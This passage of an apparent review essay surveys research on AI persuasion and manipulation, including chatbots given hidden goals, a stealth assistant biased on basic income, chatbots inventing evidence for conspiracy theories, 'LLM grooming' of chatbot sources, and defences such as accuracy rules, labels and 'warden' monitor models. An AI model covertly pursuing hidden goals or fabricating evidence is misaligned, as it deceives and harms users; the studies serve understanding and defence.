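Both chatbots could also use ordinary arguments. Even with explicit instructions, about 70% of replies contained none of the eight tactics the researchers looked for. If people changed their minds mainly because of the facts and reasons they read, as the political experiments suggest, adding guilt to some replies would make little difference.

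Measurement error may also have hidden a real relationship. A language model identified the tactics, with 95% accuracy on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, because that was where they had tested the method. The explicit instructions did help in two other cases, by strengthening views on finance and getting people to switch supplements. Manipulation may work better on those subjects, but this can't be checked without counts of the tactics.

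Removing every appeal to guilt would reduce process harm, but the model might still be just as good at selling people the wrong fund.

### Predicting changes in belief

An experiment on everyday advice found a similar gap between manipulative language and its effects. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States talk to GPT-4o about questions such as whether to start investing or how to cope with loneliness. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal, either a beneficial one or a harmful one such as making the user dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

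The researchers then applied several existing tests for manipulation and unethical persuasion to the transcripts. Almost none of the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which had a correlation of only 0.14.

Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read each conversation and the person's first rating, then estimated the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the best model explained only about a fifth of the variation between people.

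The average errors were large, at 14.3 points for GPT-4o and 16.6 for Llama 3.1 70B. Predicting no change for everybody would have given an average error of just under 16 points, slightly better than Llama's, because people's beliefs moved by that much on average in one direction or the other.

The models could predict to some extent from the conversation who would be persuaded, and adding each person's demographic details and personality scores made little difference. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's model improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424.

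A persuader might still be able to use such weak predictions. The reward model in the large British political study made open models more persuasive just by ranking possible replies to the same person. Shen and colleagues tested a different task, predicting how far each person's belief would move by the end of a conversation. Their results suggest that a company could not rely on today's models to predict which customers a hidden goal would affect most.

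## Propaganda chatbots and covert accounts on social media

A propagandist usually has to win people's attention, often from those who don't want to discuss politics, while a company that gives its shopping assistant a hidden goal already has the customer's attention.

Propagandists can use AI in four main ways. They can run a chatbot openly under their own name. They can covertly run AI accounts that pose as ordinary people in conversations with other users. They can use AI to write posts, comments and articles in bulk, which are static content because the text doesn't change in response to readers. Or they can fill the web with false material in the hope that public chatbots such as ChatGPT will repeat it to users, though they don't control what those chatbots say.

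With all of these, counting posts or accounts is fairly easy. Finding out how many people saw them is harder, and showing that they changed anyone's mind is harder still.

### Netanyahu's Messenger chatbot

Benjamin Netanyahu's campaign ran a chatbot on Facebook Messenger during both of Israel's 2019 elections. In *Dark Cycles*, Ben-David and Carmi (2024) documented the chatbot from its launch in January until September, using two research accounts. One account always pressed the buttons that favoured Netanyahu, and the other tried different paths through the conversation.

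The chatbot wrote as if it were Netanyahu. It asked if it could put "a small question", then asked whether the user had voted for his party, Likud, in the past and whether they would this time. Later it sent videos and quizzes. One message asked whether the user would vote for a candidate supported by Iran, and the only answers available were "No way", "Never" and "Are you nuts?". The chatbot started every exchange. When the researchers tried to start one, it replied that it would be in touch soon.

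Shortly before each election, the chatbot began to recruit canvassers. It gave users a script, a stranger's phone number and a button that opened their phone's dialler. After the call, it asked whether the stranger was a supporter, an opponent or undecided, then offered another number. Only the account that had said it would vote for Netanyahu received these requests.

The campaign could therefore collect users' voting intentions from their answers and other people's from the calls. The chatbot also asked users for personal details of friends and relatives who supported Likud. It used the correct Hebrew forms for each user's gender, so it evidently had some information from their Facebook profile. Messenger also allowed developers to link users to outside records, but Ben-David and Carmi couldn't see what the campaign stored.

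Likud disputed press reports that it kept a secret database classifying more than a million voters by their politics, and that a network of fake Twitter accounts was promoting Netanyahu. These denials did not concern the chatbot.

In September, Facebook suspended the chatbot for 24 hours over a calling script that contained a warning about a government that would trust Arabs "who want to annihilate us all". The chatbot then published polling figures two days before the vote, when Israeli law forbids this, and the Central Elections Committee ordered Facebook to suspend it for five hours on election day. Ben-David was among those who had petitioned the committee, using evidence from the study.

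Ben-David and Carmi describe the quizzes as "training" that shapes how users think. But they studied the chatbot's design, and a supporter who pressed "Never" may already have agreed. They couldn't estimate how many people used the chatbot or whether it influenced them. The campaign ran 67 versions of its advertisement for the chatbot in March 2019, but that number measures only the campaign's activity.

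This chatbot adapted to people much less than Rosenberg's feedback loop would. The most important cue was whether someone supported Netanyahu, and the campaign used it to find volunteers, not to choose arguments for opponents. That may have been sensible, since most of the extra signatures in the British petition experiments came from people who already supported the cause.

### Covert accounts and fake institutes

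The clearest documented case of covert AI accounts arguing with strangers is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit. Known state operations have mostly used AI for other kinds of writing. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that many operations using ChatGPT had it write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These exchanges looked like conversations, but they could persuade only onlookers.

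Writing comments in bulk is a simpler job. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Americans were already arguing about data centres, so a rise in complaints about them wouldn't show that the campaign had worked.

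Other operations have tried to look respectable. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website carried copied and misattributed academic work and a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia. OpenAI concluded that the campaign was elaborate but seemed to have reached relatively small audiences.

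Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 got further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark", from Russia, and "Bogus Bylines", from Iran. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. The Russians ran a research centre in Latin America through a fake persona called Mia Clark. They mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

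OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale for how far an operation's material spreads. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. None of the five operations in its first report of this kind, in 2024, scored above 2. A high score is evidence of reach, but people can see or repeat a story without believing it.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to Dark Clark's success. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign content. They did use it for some fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by local employees, who didn't know they were working for Russians.

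The internal reports are useful evidence of what the operators were doing. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that they give details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. They are less reliable as evidence of impact, because the operatives who said that news outlets had picked up their false stories were reporting to a boss and had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

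OpenAI's findings also cover only the accounts it catches on its own service. An operator who runs an open model on their own computers wouldn't appear in them, so the known cases may not be typical.

### False material in chatbots' answers

The best-known example of planting material for chatbots is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian stories in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that their real purpose is to get these stories into the data that chatbots are trained on or search, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

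NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. Later that year, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was doubtful.

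The choice of questions probably explains much of this gap. NewsGuard's method includes leading questions and requests to write something that promotes the false claim, while an ordinary user may never ask about these stories. Alyukov and colleagues found that the sites tended to surface on obscure topics, where a chatbot has few reliable sources. On that explanation, the sites appeared because good information was scarce, and the network hadn't necessarily changed how the chatbots worked. Both tests are now old, and neither measured whether anyone believed the answers.

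One advantage of planting material over the other methods is that the propagandist doesn't need to attract the user's attention, because the user has asked the question and wants an answer.

### Swarms

A "swarm" would be a large group of AI accounts that coordinate, keep up separate identities for months and adjust their messages to people's reactions, with little human supervision. This is a forecast, whereas in the operations described above, people were in charge and used ChatGPT for particular writing tasks.

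A swarm could in principle work like the adaptive fitness coaches, trying several versions of a claim on a community and repeating whichever got the best response. But its feedback would mostly be likes and replies, and an angry reply might mean the message had failed. The accounts would also need real readers, which the operations in OpenAI's 2024 report didn't attract.

### The 73 people who talked to a chatbot

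Only 73 of 8,000 people agreed to discuss politics with an AI when researchers at Yale advertised on Facebook, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in Science.

The primary source is *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to have a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 accepted, but most of them probably scrolled past it without considering the offer, so the result doesn't show how many would accept if asked directly.

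| Stage | People | Share of those who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | 8,253 | 100% |
| Wrote to the chatbot at least once | 102 | 1.2% |
| Wrote at least twice | 73 | 0.9% |

In a separate survey experiment by the same researchers, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. If it had the same effect on these 73 people and none on everyone else, the average effect over everyone who saw the advertisement would be:

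13 × 73 ÷ 8,253 = 0.115 points.

Rounding to 8,000 gives 0.12, but either way the campaign would gain about nine or ten supporters from more than 8,000 people. A month later, the effect in the survey experiment had fallen to about 5 points, which would leave the campaign with three or four supporters.

Nobody measured the opinions of the 73, so this is only an illustration. The transcripts also looked different, which made Chen and colleagues suspect that their survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came from Meta. Newer models may be more persuasive than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they used, but doubling the effect would raise the average only to 0.23 points. Getting ten times as many people to reply would make much more difference.

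People's stated willingness to take part in AI-mediated political outreach is a poor guide to how many will reply. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), it averaged 3.58 out of 7 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain, just below the middle of the scale. Real campaigns get far fewer replies than this suggests. Tadepalli cites one from the 2026 American midterm elections in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to a chatbot that sent text messages. Between 10% and 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people contacted.

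### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chatbots can still be a good investment when response rates are low, because an automated conversation costs very little. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter costs between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, depending on how the campaign recruited people, and $100 with ordinary video advertising. Simon (2026) cites this comparison in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* as a sign of how cheap persuasion has become.

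The comparison depends heavily on an assumption about how much less effective video advertisements are in real life than in an experiment where people have to watch them. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used 1% for the advertisements but made no such reduction for the chatbot.

At $50 per thousand views, each view costs 5 cents. If a view has 1% of a five-point effect, advertising would cost $100 per persuaded voter. At the median expert's figure of 14%, it would cost about $7, much less than a chatbot.

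The experiments behind these estimates also found no advantage for conversation. In the first, the chatbot did about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students, immediately and five weeks later. In the second, real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements did slightly better than the chatbot on one measure and equally well on another.

That looks inconsistent with the later experiments in which AI beat professional canvassers. One possible reason is that these chatbots wrote much less. They typically produced between 258 and 281 words in a whole conversation, while the full-speed AI in the later experiments wrote 294 words in a single message. If people are persuaded mainly by facts, such short conversations left little room for them. Chen and colleagues had also instructed their chatbots to listen, build rapport and acknowledge emotions, the style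 that did comparatively badly in the large British study.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

An AI company already has millions of users, so it wouldn't need advertisements to find people to talk to. It could quietly instruct its chatbot to favour one side of a political question. A clumsy version would resemble what happened in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

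Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler version. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already had an AI assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. Everyone used the new assistant for four weeks to get used to it.

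The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the stealth group, the assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these groups also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot inside a survey.

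| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words | 54 that mentioned basic income, per stealth conversation | 212 in the whole conversation |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is very small. The true effect could be anywhere from zero to about twice that size. The weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear effect.

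The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, although the researchers had chosen the subject because it is relevant to jobs and money. After five weeks, the assistant had raised it with only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

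Low exposure explains only part of the result. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on people who heard it because of the experiment is roughly 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered many openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose conversations had offered few, but they were no more persuaded.

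The timing of the surveys exaggerates the contrast, because people answered immediately after the open conversation but sometimes weeks after the assistant had last mentioned basic income. Among people whose chats gave the assistant an opening to raise the subject within a day of the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations. In earlier political experiments, about a third of a conversation's effect remained after a month. A third of the open conversation's 0.36 would be 0.12, which is still more than three times the overall stealth effect.

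The survey chatbot was far more persuasive than the stealth assistant, even though the stealth assistant had weeks of contact with its users and, in many cases, a summary of their preferences. The survey chatbot was unfamiliar to users but could discuss the subject at length. The stealth assistant said little about the subject, and its familiarity with users evidently didn't make up for that. However, the two conditions differed in too many ways to measure the effect of personal knowledge alone.

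A smaller test on the same platform suggests that subtle instructions work better once the subject comes up. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly told to be more positive about the subject with some participants. Those participants' views of social media became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later.

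The stealth group was slightly more likely to think that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried this would risk losing customers. The stealth group didn't use the assistant less during the study, but participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment can't show how many would otherwise have left.

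### Whether the laboratory results carry over

Three writers argued in the autumn of 2026 that AI is much less persuasive in the real world than in experiments. Simon's argument is mainly about attention. In this view, being persuasive is easy, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Experiments pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign has to find people who will do it unprompted. Response rates to advertisements and text messages support the point about attention.

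One reply is that a growing number of people start these conversations themselves. The Chinese commentary, for instance, was written by someone who now routinely asks AI about stories in the news. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude in the United States in late September 2026, which found that about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be politically engaged, and such people tend to have the firmest views.

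However, these are small shares of a very large number of conversations, and a biased assistant can reach people much more easily than an advertiser can. In the experiment, the assistant reached 60% of its users, while fewer than 1% of the people who saw the Meta advertisement held even a short conversation. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

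Tadepalli makes the strongest claim, that persuasion in studies does not translate to the real world. The evidence comes partly from the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. About 90% of that came from Republicans, who lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

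This shows little more than that AI advertising didn't produce a large swing to the Republicans. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the party might have done even worse without the advertisements. An advertisement made with AI is also static, so we couldn't infer from its failure whether a conversation persuades people, which is what the experiments measured.

Tadepalli's other main evidence is that foreign influence operations were weak, according to OpenAI's 2024 report. By the time the essay appeared in November 2026, OpenAI had already given Dark Clark a much higher rating. That weakens the claim that these operations never reach real audiences, but it doesn't show that AI was the reason for the higher rating, since Dark Clark relied heavily on human staff and old-fashioned deception.

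Forethought, a research organisation, makes a more cautious version of the argument. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. Overall ability here includes building relationships, holding public attention and inventing new ideologies, as well as winning arguments. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently limited influence on the world than to the experiments, but says that both kinds of evidence are uncertain.

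Linch also gives reasons why experiments might underestimate how persuasive AI can be. Published studies usually test outdated models, and ethical rules limit what researchers can let a chatbot do. The Reddit accounts invented personal histories, and Linch considers that experiment more realistic because illegitimate persuasion is likely to be dishonest. Limited influence so far might also mean that few people have seriously tried. But the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer, quoted in the Science feature, thinks people may already be close to the limit of how far anyone can persuade them, in which case better models would add little.

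Part of the disagreement persists because election results are poorly suited to detecting effects of this size. Suppose 1.7% of the voters a campaign contacts reply to its chatbot, and the chatbot wins over an extra 13 in every 100 of those who reply. The average effect on everyone contacted would be 0.22 percentage points. A campaign could test for this effect by choosing at random which voters to contact and then surveying everyone in both groups, including those who never replied. By a standard calculation, it would need about 800,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if it also knew their earlier views.

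## Defences tested in experiments

A good defence would block harmful persuasion without blocking helpful persuasion. Conspiracy theories are a convenient way to test this, because it is usually clear whether persuasion about them is harmful or helpful. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had a chatbot argue with 2,190 people about a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief fell by about 20%. The researchers warned that the same technology could talk people into conspiracy theories, according to an article by MIT Sloan.

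### Talking people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this possibility with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory, then asked for a second rating. In three of the four experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

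The table shows how far the average rating moved and what share of the chatbot's claims in favour of the theory were rated as false by a fact-checking model.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with an accuracy rule | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
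| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without the accuracy rule, the chatbots were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Chatbots that invented more evidence weren't clearly more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's or Grok's, yet Claude moved people towards the theory at least as much.

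The experiments had no group that talked about something unrelated, so the individual changes are less certain than the gap between the two groups, which was about 26 points in the first experiment. Everyone was undecided at the start, so the results don't show whether a chatbot could convert someone who thinks the theory is nonsense.

Debunking did produce complete changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

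However, people rated the misleading chatbot more highly. They scored its arguments 4.1 out of 5 on average, against 3.8 for the debunking chatbot, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after talking to the misleading chatbot and by 0.37 after the debunking one, so a rise in trust didn't indicate that a chatbot had told the truth. The misleading chatbot may have rated better because it was agreeing with people, who had picked theories they found partly believable. A pooled analysis of all four experiments seems to show slightly better ratings for the debunking chatbots, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

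In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. Conversations in favour of the theory had much less effect. The proportion who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither increase was statistically significant. It didn't clearly change with Gemini.

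Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. That would slow the spread of AI-induced beliefs, although nobody published the posts in the experiment. Someone who keeps a belief private can still act on it, for example by refusing a vaccine.

### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues withdrew GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, about 60%, while debunking worked about as well as before. The two figures come from separately recruited samples, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one, but the difference is large.

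Part of the reduction came from GPT-4o changing sides. In about 15% of conversations, it didn't argue for the theory as instructed. It often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in this group. In the other conversations, it raised belief by roughly 7.6 points, 64% of the effect without the rule. By this estimate, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the reduction and changing sides for the rest.

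The remaining effect shows that a chatbot can mislead people with true statements, so a rule that each claim must be accurate doesn't guarantee an honest conclusion. To suggest that the Moon landings were faked, for instance, a chatbot could say that NASA probably erased its original Apollo 11 tapes without mentioning that other recordings of the broadcast survive. In the quarter of ordinary GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it by 11.5 points.

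The rule also depends on whoever writes the chatbot's instructions, and an operator who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will leave it out. A charity or campaign that wants to persuade people honestly has a good reason to add it, since the most persuasive political chatbots tended to be less accurate.

### Models that refuse

A model can also refuse to mislead people even when the operator tells it to. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to argue for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in most of the others, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. People's belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average.

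Refusal by the model was the strongest protection in the four experiments. It doesn't rely on the operator's good intentions, but it does depend on the model's developer. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the same instructions in 88% to 97% of conversations. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did so in 97%, as often as a version that FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, had trained not to refuse. An operator whose model refuses can therefore switch to one that complies, or retrain an open model.

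Refusal also relies on the model's judgement about which theories are false. The fact-checking model rated 91% of participants' theories as false, 2% as true and the rest in between. One common theory was that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which scientists have not settled. A model that refused to argue for anything regarded as a conspiracy theory would sometimes block a legitimate argument.

### Corrections

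After the conversation, everyone whose chatbot had argued for the theory learned that it might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below the starting point.

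The correction therefore more than reversed the average harm. But it came immediately, and Costello and colleagues didn't test whether it would work as well on a belief held for a month. People also learned that the first chatbot had deceived them, so it is unclear how much the individual rebuttals added.

Outside an experiment, a correction requires someone who knows what the chatbot said and can reach the person it misled. A dishonest operator has the transcript but no reason to correct the user. Users also have the transcript and could ask another chatbot to check it, but only if they already suspect that something is wrong.

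### AI labels

Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and its true effect is probably less than 2 points in either direction. Nearly everyone who saw the label believed it.

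Some earlier studies had found that people respond less favourably to messages they believe an AI wrote. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments to be less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match its effect on their views.

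Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label in live conversations with 1,500 British adults. A chatbot speaking for a campaign moved opinions by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. People learned very little from the label, because at least 98% of each group already recognised that they were talking to an AI.

When people can't tell whether they are talking to a chatbot, labelling it as AI might even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some people that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, although a language model wrote all the replies. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed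 their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed, so they may have seen little point in arguing with it.

This could help explain why people in the GPT-4 debates agreed more with opponents they thought were AI. But the effect doesn't appear in every experiment. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which debunking worked whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI. Arguing back may matter less when the conversation is mainly about evidence.

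Labels can still be worthwhile because they let people decide whether to have the conversation. The experiments couldn't measure this, since everyone had to read the message or talk to the chatbot. Members of r/changemyview never had that choice. Consent also requires some idea of what the AI is for. Someone may be happy to ask an AI about a policy but not to talk to one run by a campaign, and an "AI-generated" label doesn't distinguish between the two.

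### Warnings about persuasion

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. This disclosure cut the change in opinion to 6.3 points, about half the effect in the other groups. People who saw it also argued back more, found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

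An operator therefore has good reasons to withhold its instructions or disclose false ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of instructions should be binding and open to audit.

People can be given a general warning without the operator's help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate them, and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the persuasive effect of political conversations with chatbots by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%), though the average reduction was only about 2 points out of 100. Also telling some people which side their chatbot would take made no clear difference.

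A browser, a school or an election authority could give such a warning. But participants in both studies saw the warning just before a single conversation, and people might stop noticing one that appeared every day.

Warnings may also weaken honest persuasion. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked to ChatGPT about an economic policy misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A politician could protect a false belief by telling supporters that the chatbot correcting them is biased.

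Debunking conspiracy theories may be more robust to warnings. According to Nautilus' *Conspiracy theorists can be deprogrammed*, it worked just as well when participants in a follow-up study were told that the AI would try to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand also think that warnings may affect factual beliefs differently from political attitudes, but they tested only political topics.

### Assistants that warn the user

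A more targeted defence is a second model that follows the conversation and intervenes only when it detects manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with help from an AI: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate.

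Half of the participants also had a "warden", a second model that could send them a private note after each message from the AI. The note explained the concern and suggested what to do. The warden couldn't block or change the AI's messages, and it had no access to the AI's instructions.

| | Without a warden | With a warden |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a hidden goal got its way | 65.4% | 30.4% |

The reduction ranged from 45 percentage points for investments to 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant. The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it monitored. In simulations with AI users, even wardens no more capable than the user they protected cut the success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%.

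The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, having a warden lowered the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user.

Whether the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes depends on how common hidden goals are. If 5 in 100 conversations involved one, the warden would prevent about 2 bad decisions (5 × 0.35) and cause about 8 (95 × 0.086). It would prevent more than it caused only if at least 20 in 100 conversations had a hidden goal. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but some of the false alarms about file access merely led people to share a single file instead of a folder, which is a sensible precaution. Still, a warden like this one makes more sense for large or risky decisions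 than for everyday questions.

A warden can work without the cooperation of the operator it is watching, as long as it can read the conversation. In this experiment it served the user's interests, but an online shop would have little reason to supply a warden that objected to the shop's own sales assistant. A warden meant to help the user can still impose its own preferences. In the investment task, it encouraged some users' worries about the worst case and treated honest advice about average returns as suspicious. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that wardens could be more suspicious of some value systems than others. They also note that reading the conversation raises privacy concerns, and suggest running the warden on a model that the user controls.

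The study also tested whether personal information helped the AI manipulate people. In one of each person's two manipulative conversations, the AI had their personality scores and answers about chatbots, programming and investing. The information made no significant difference in any task, but the estimates ranged from 19 points worse to 20 points better, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

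### How much better detection could help

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested how well warnings could work if software could identify a chatbot's manipulation exactly. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on subjects such as money management, without knowing that it had a harmful aim. About half saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. Their interface then tagged each manipulative reply, and they could click to see the suspect phrase, the tactic and the aim behind it.

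People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. But before each reply, the chatbot recorded which tactic and aim it would use, and the interface took its tags from that record. The interface therefore didn't have to detect anything, and a dishonest operator wouldn't supply such a record.

When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with either. The wardens may have done better because they only had to notice that an adviser was pushing a bad option, not name the tactic.

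The study didn't include an honest chatbot, so it can't show how many false alarms a real detector would raise. It also had no group that saw only the opening notice. Since a general warning halved the effect of political chatbots, the notice may explain much of the result.

Even with the tags on screen, 40.5% of users' messages showed no resistance, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who went along with the chatbot more often also moved further towards its aim. That fits Tomaino's finding about arguing back, but people may also have argued less because they had already changed their minds.

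### Training users

Teaching people about AI in advance requires only their time. Fan, Ge and colleagues (*Train Yourself as an LLM*, 2026) tested a game of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model. They predict the next word, imitate good answers and choose the reply that people would prefer, much as a model does in training. Some examples show how a model can flatter, manipulate or appeal to emotions.

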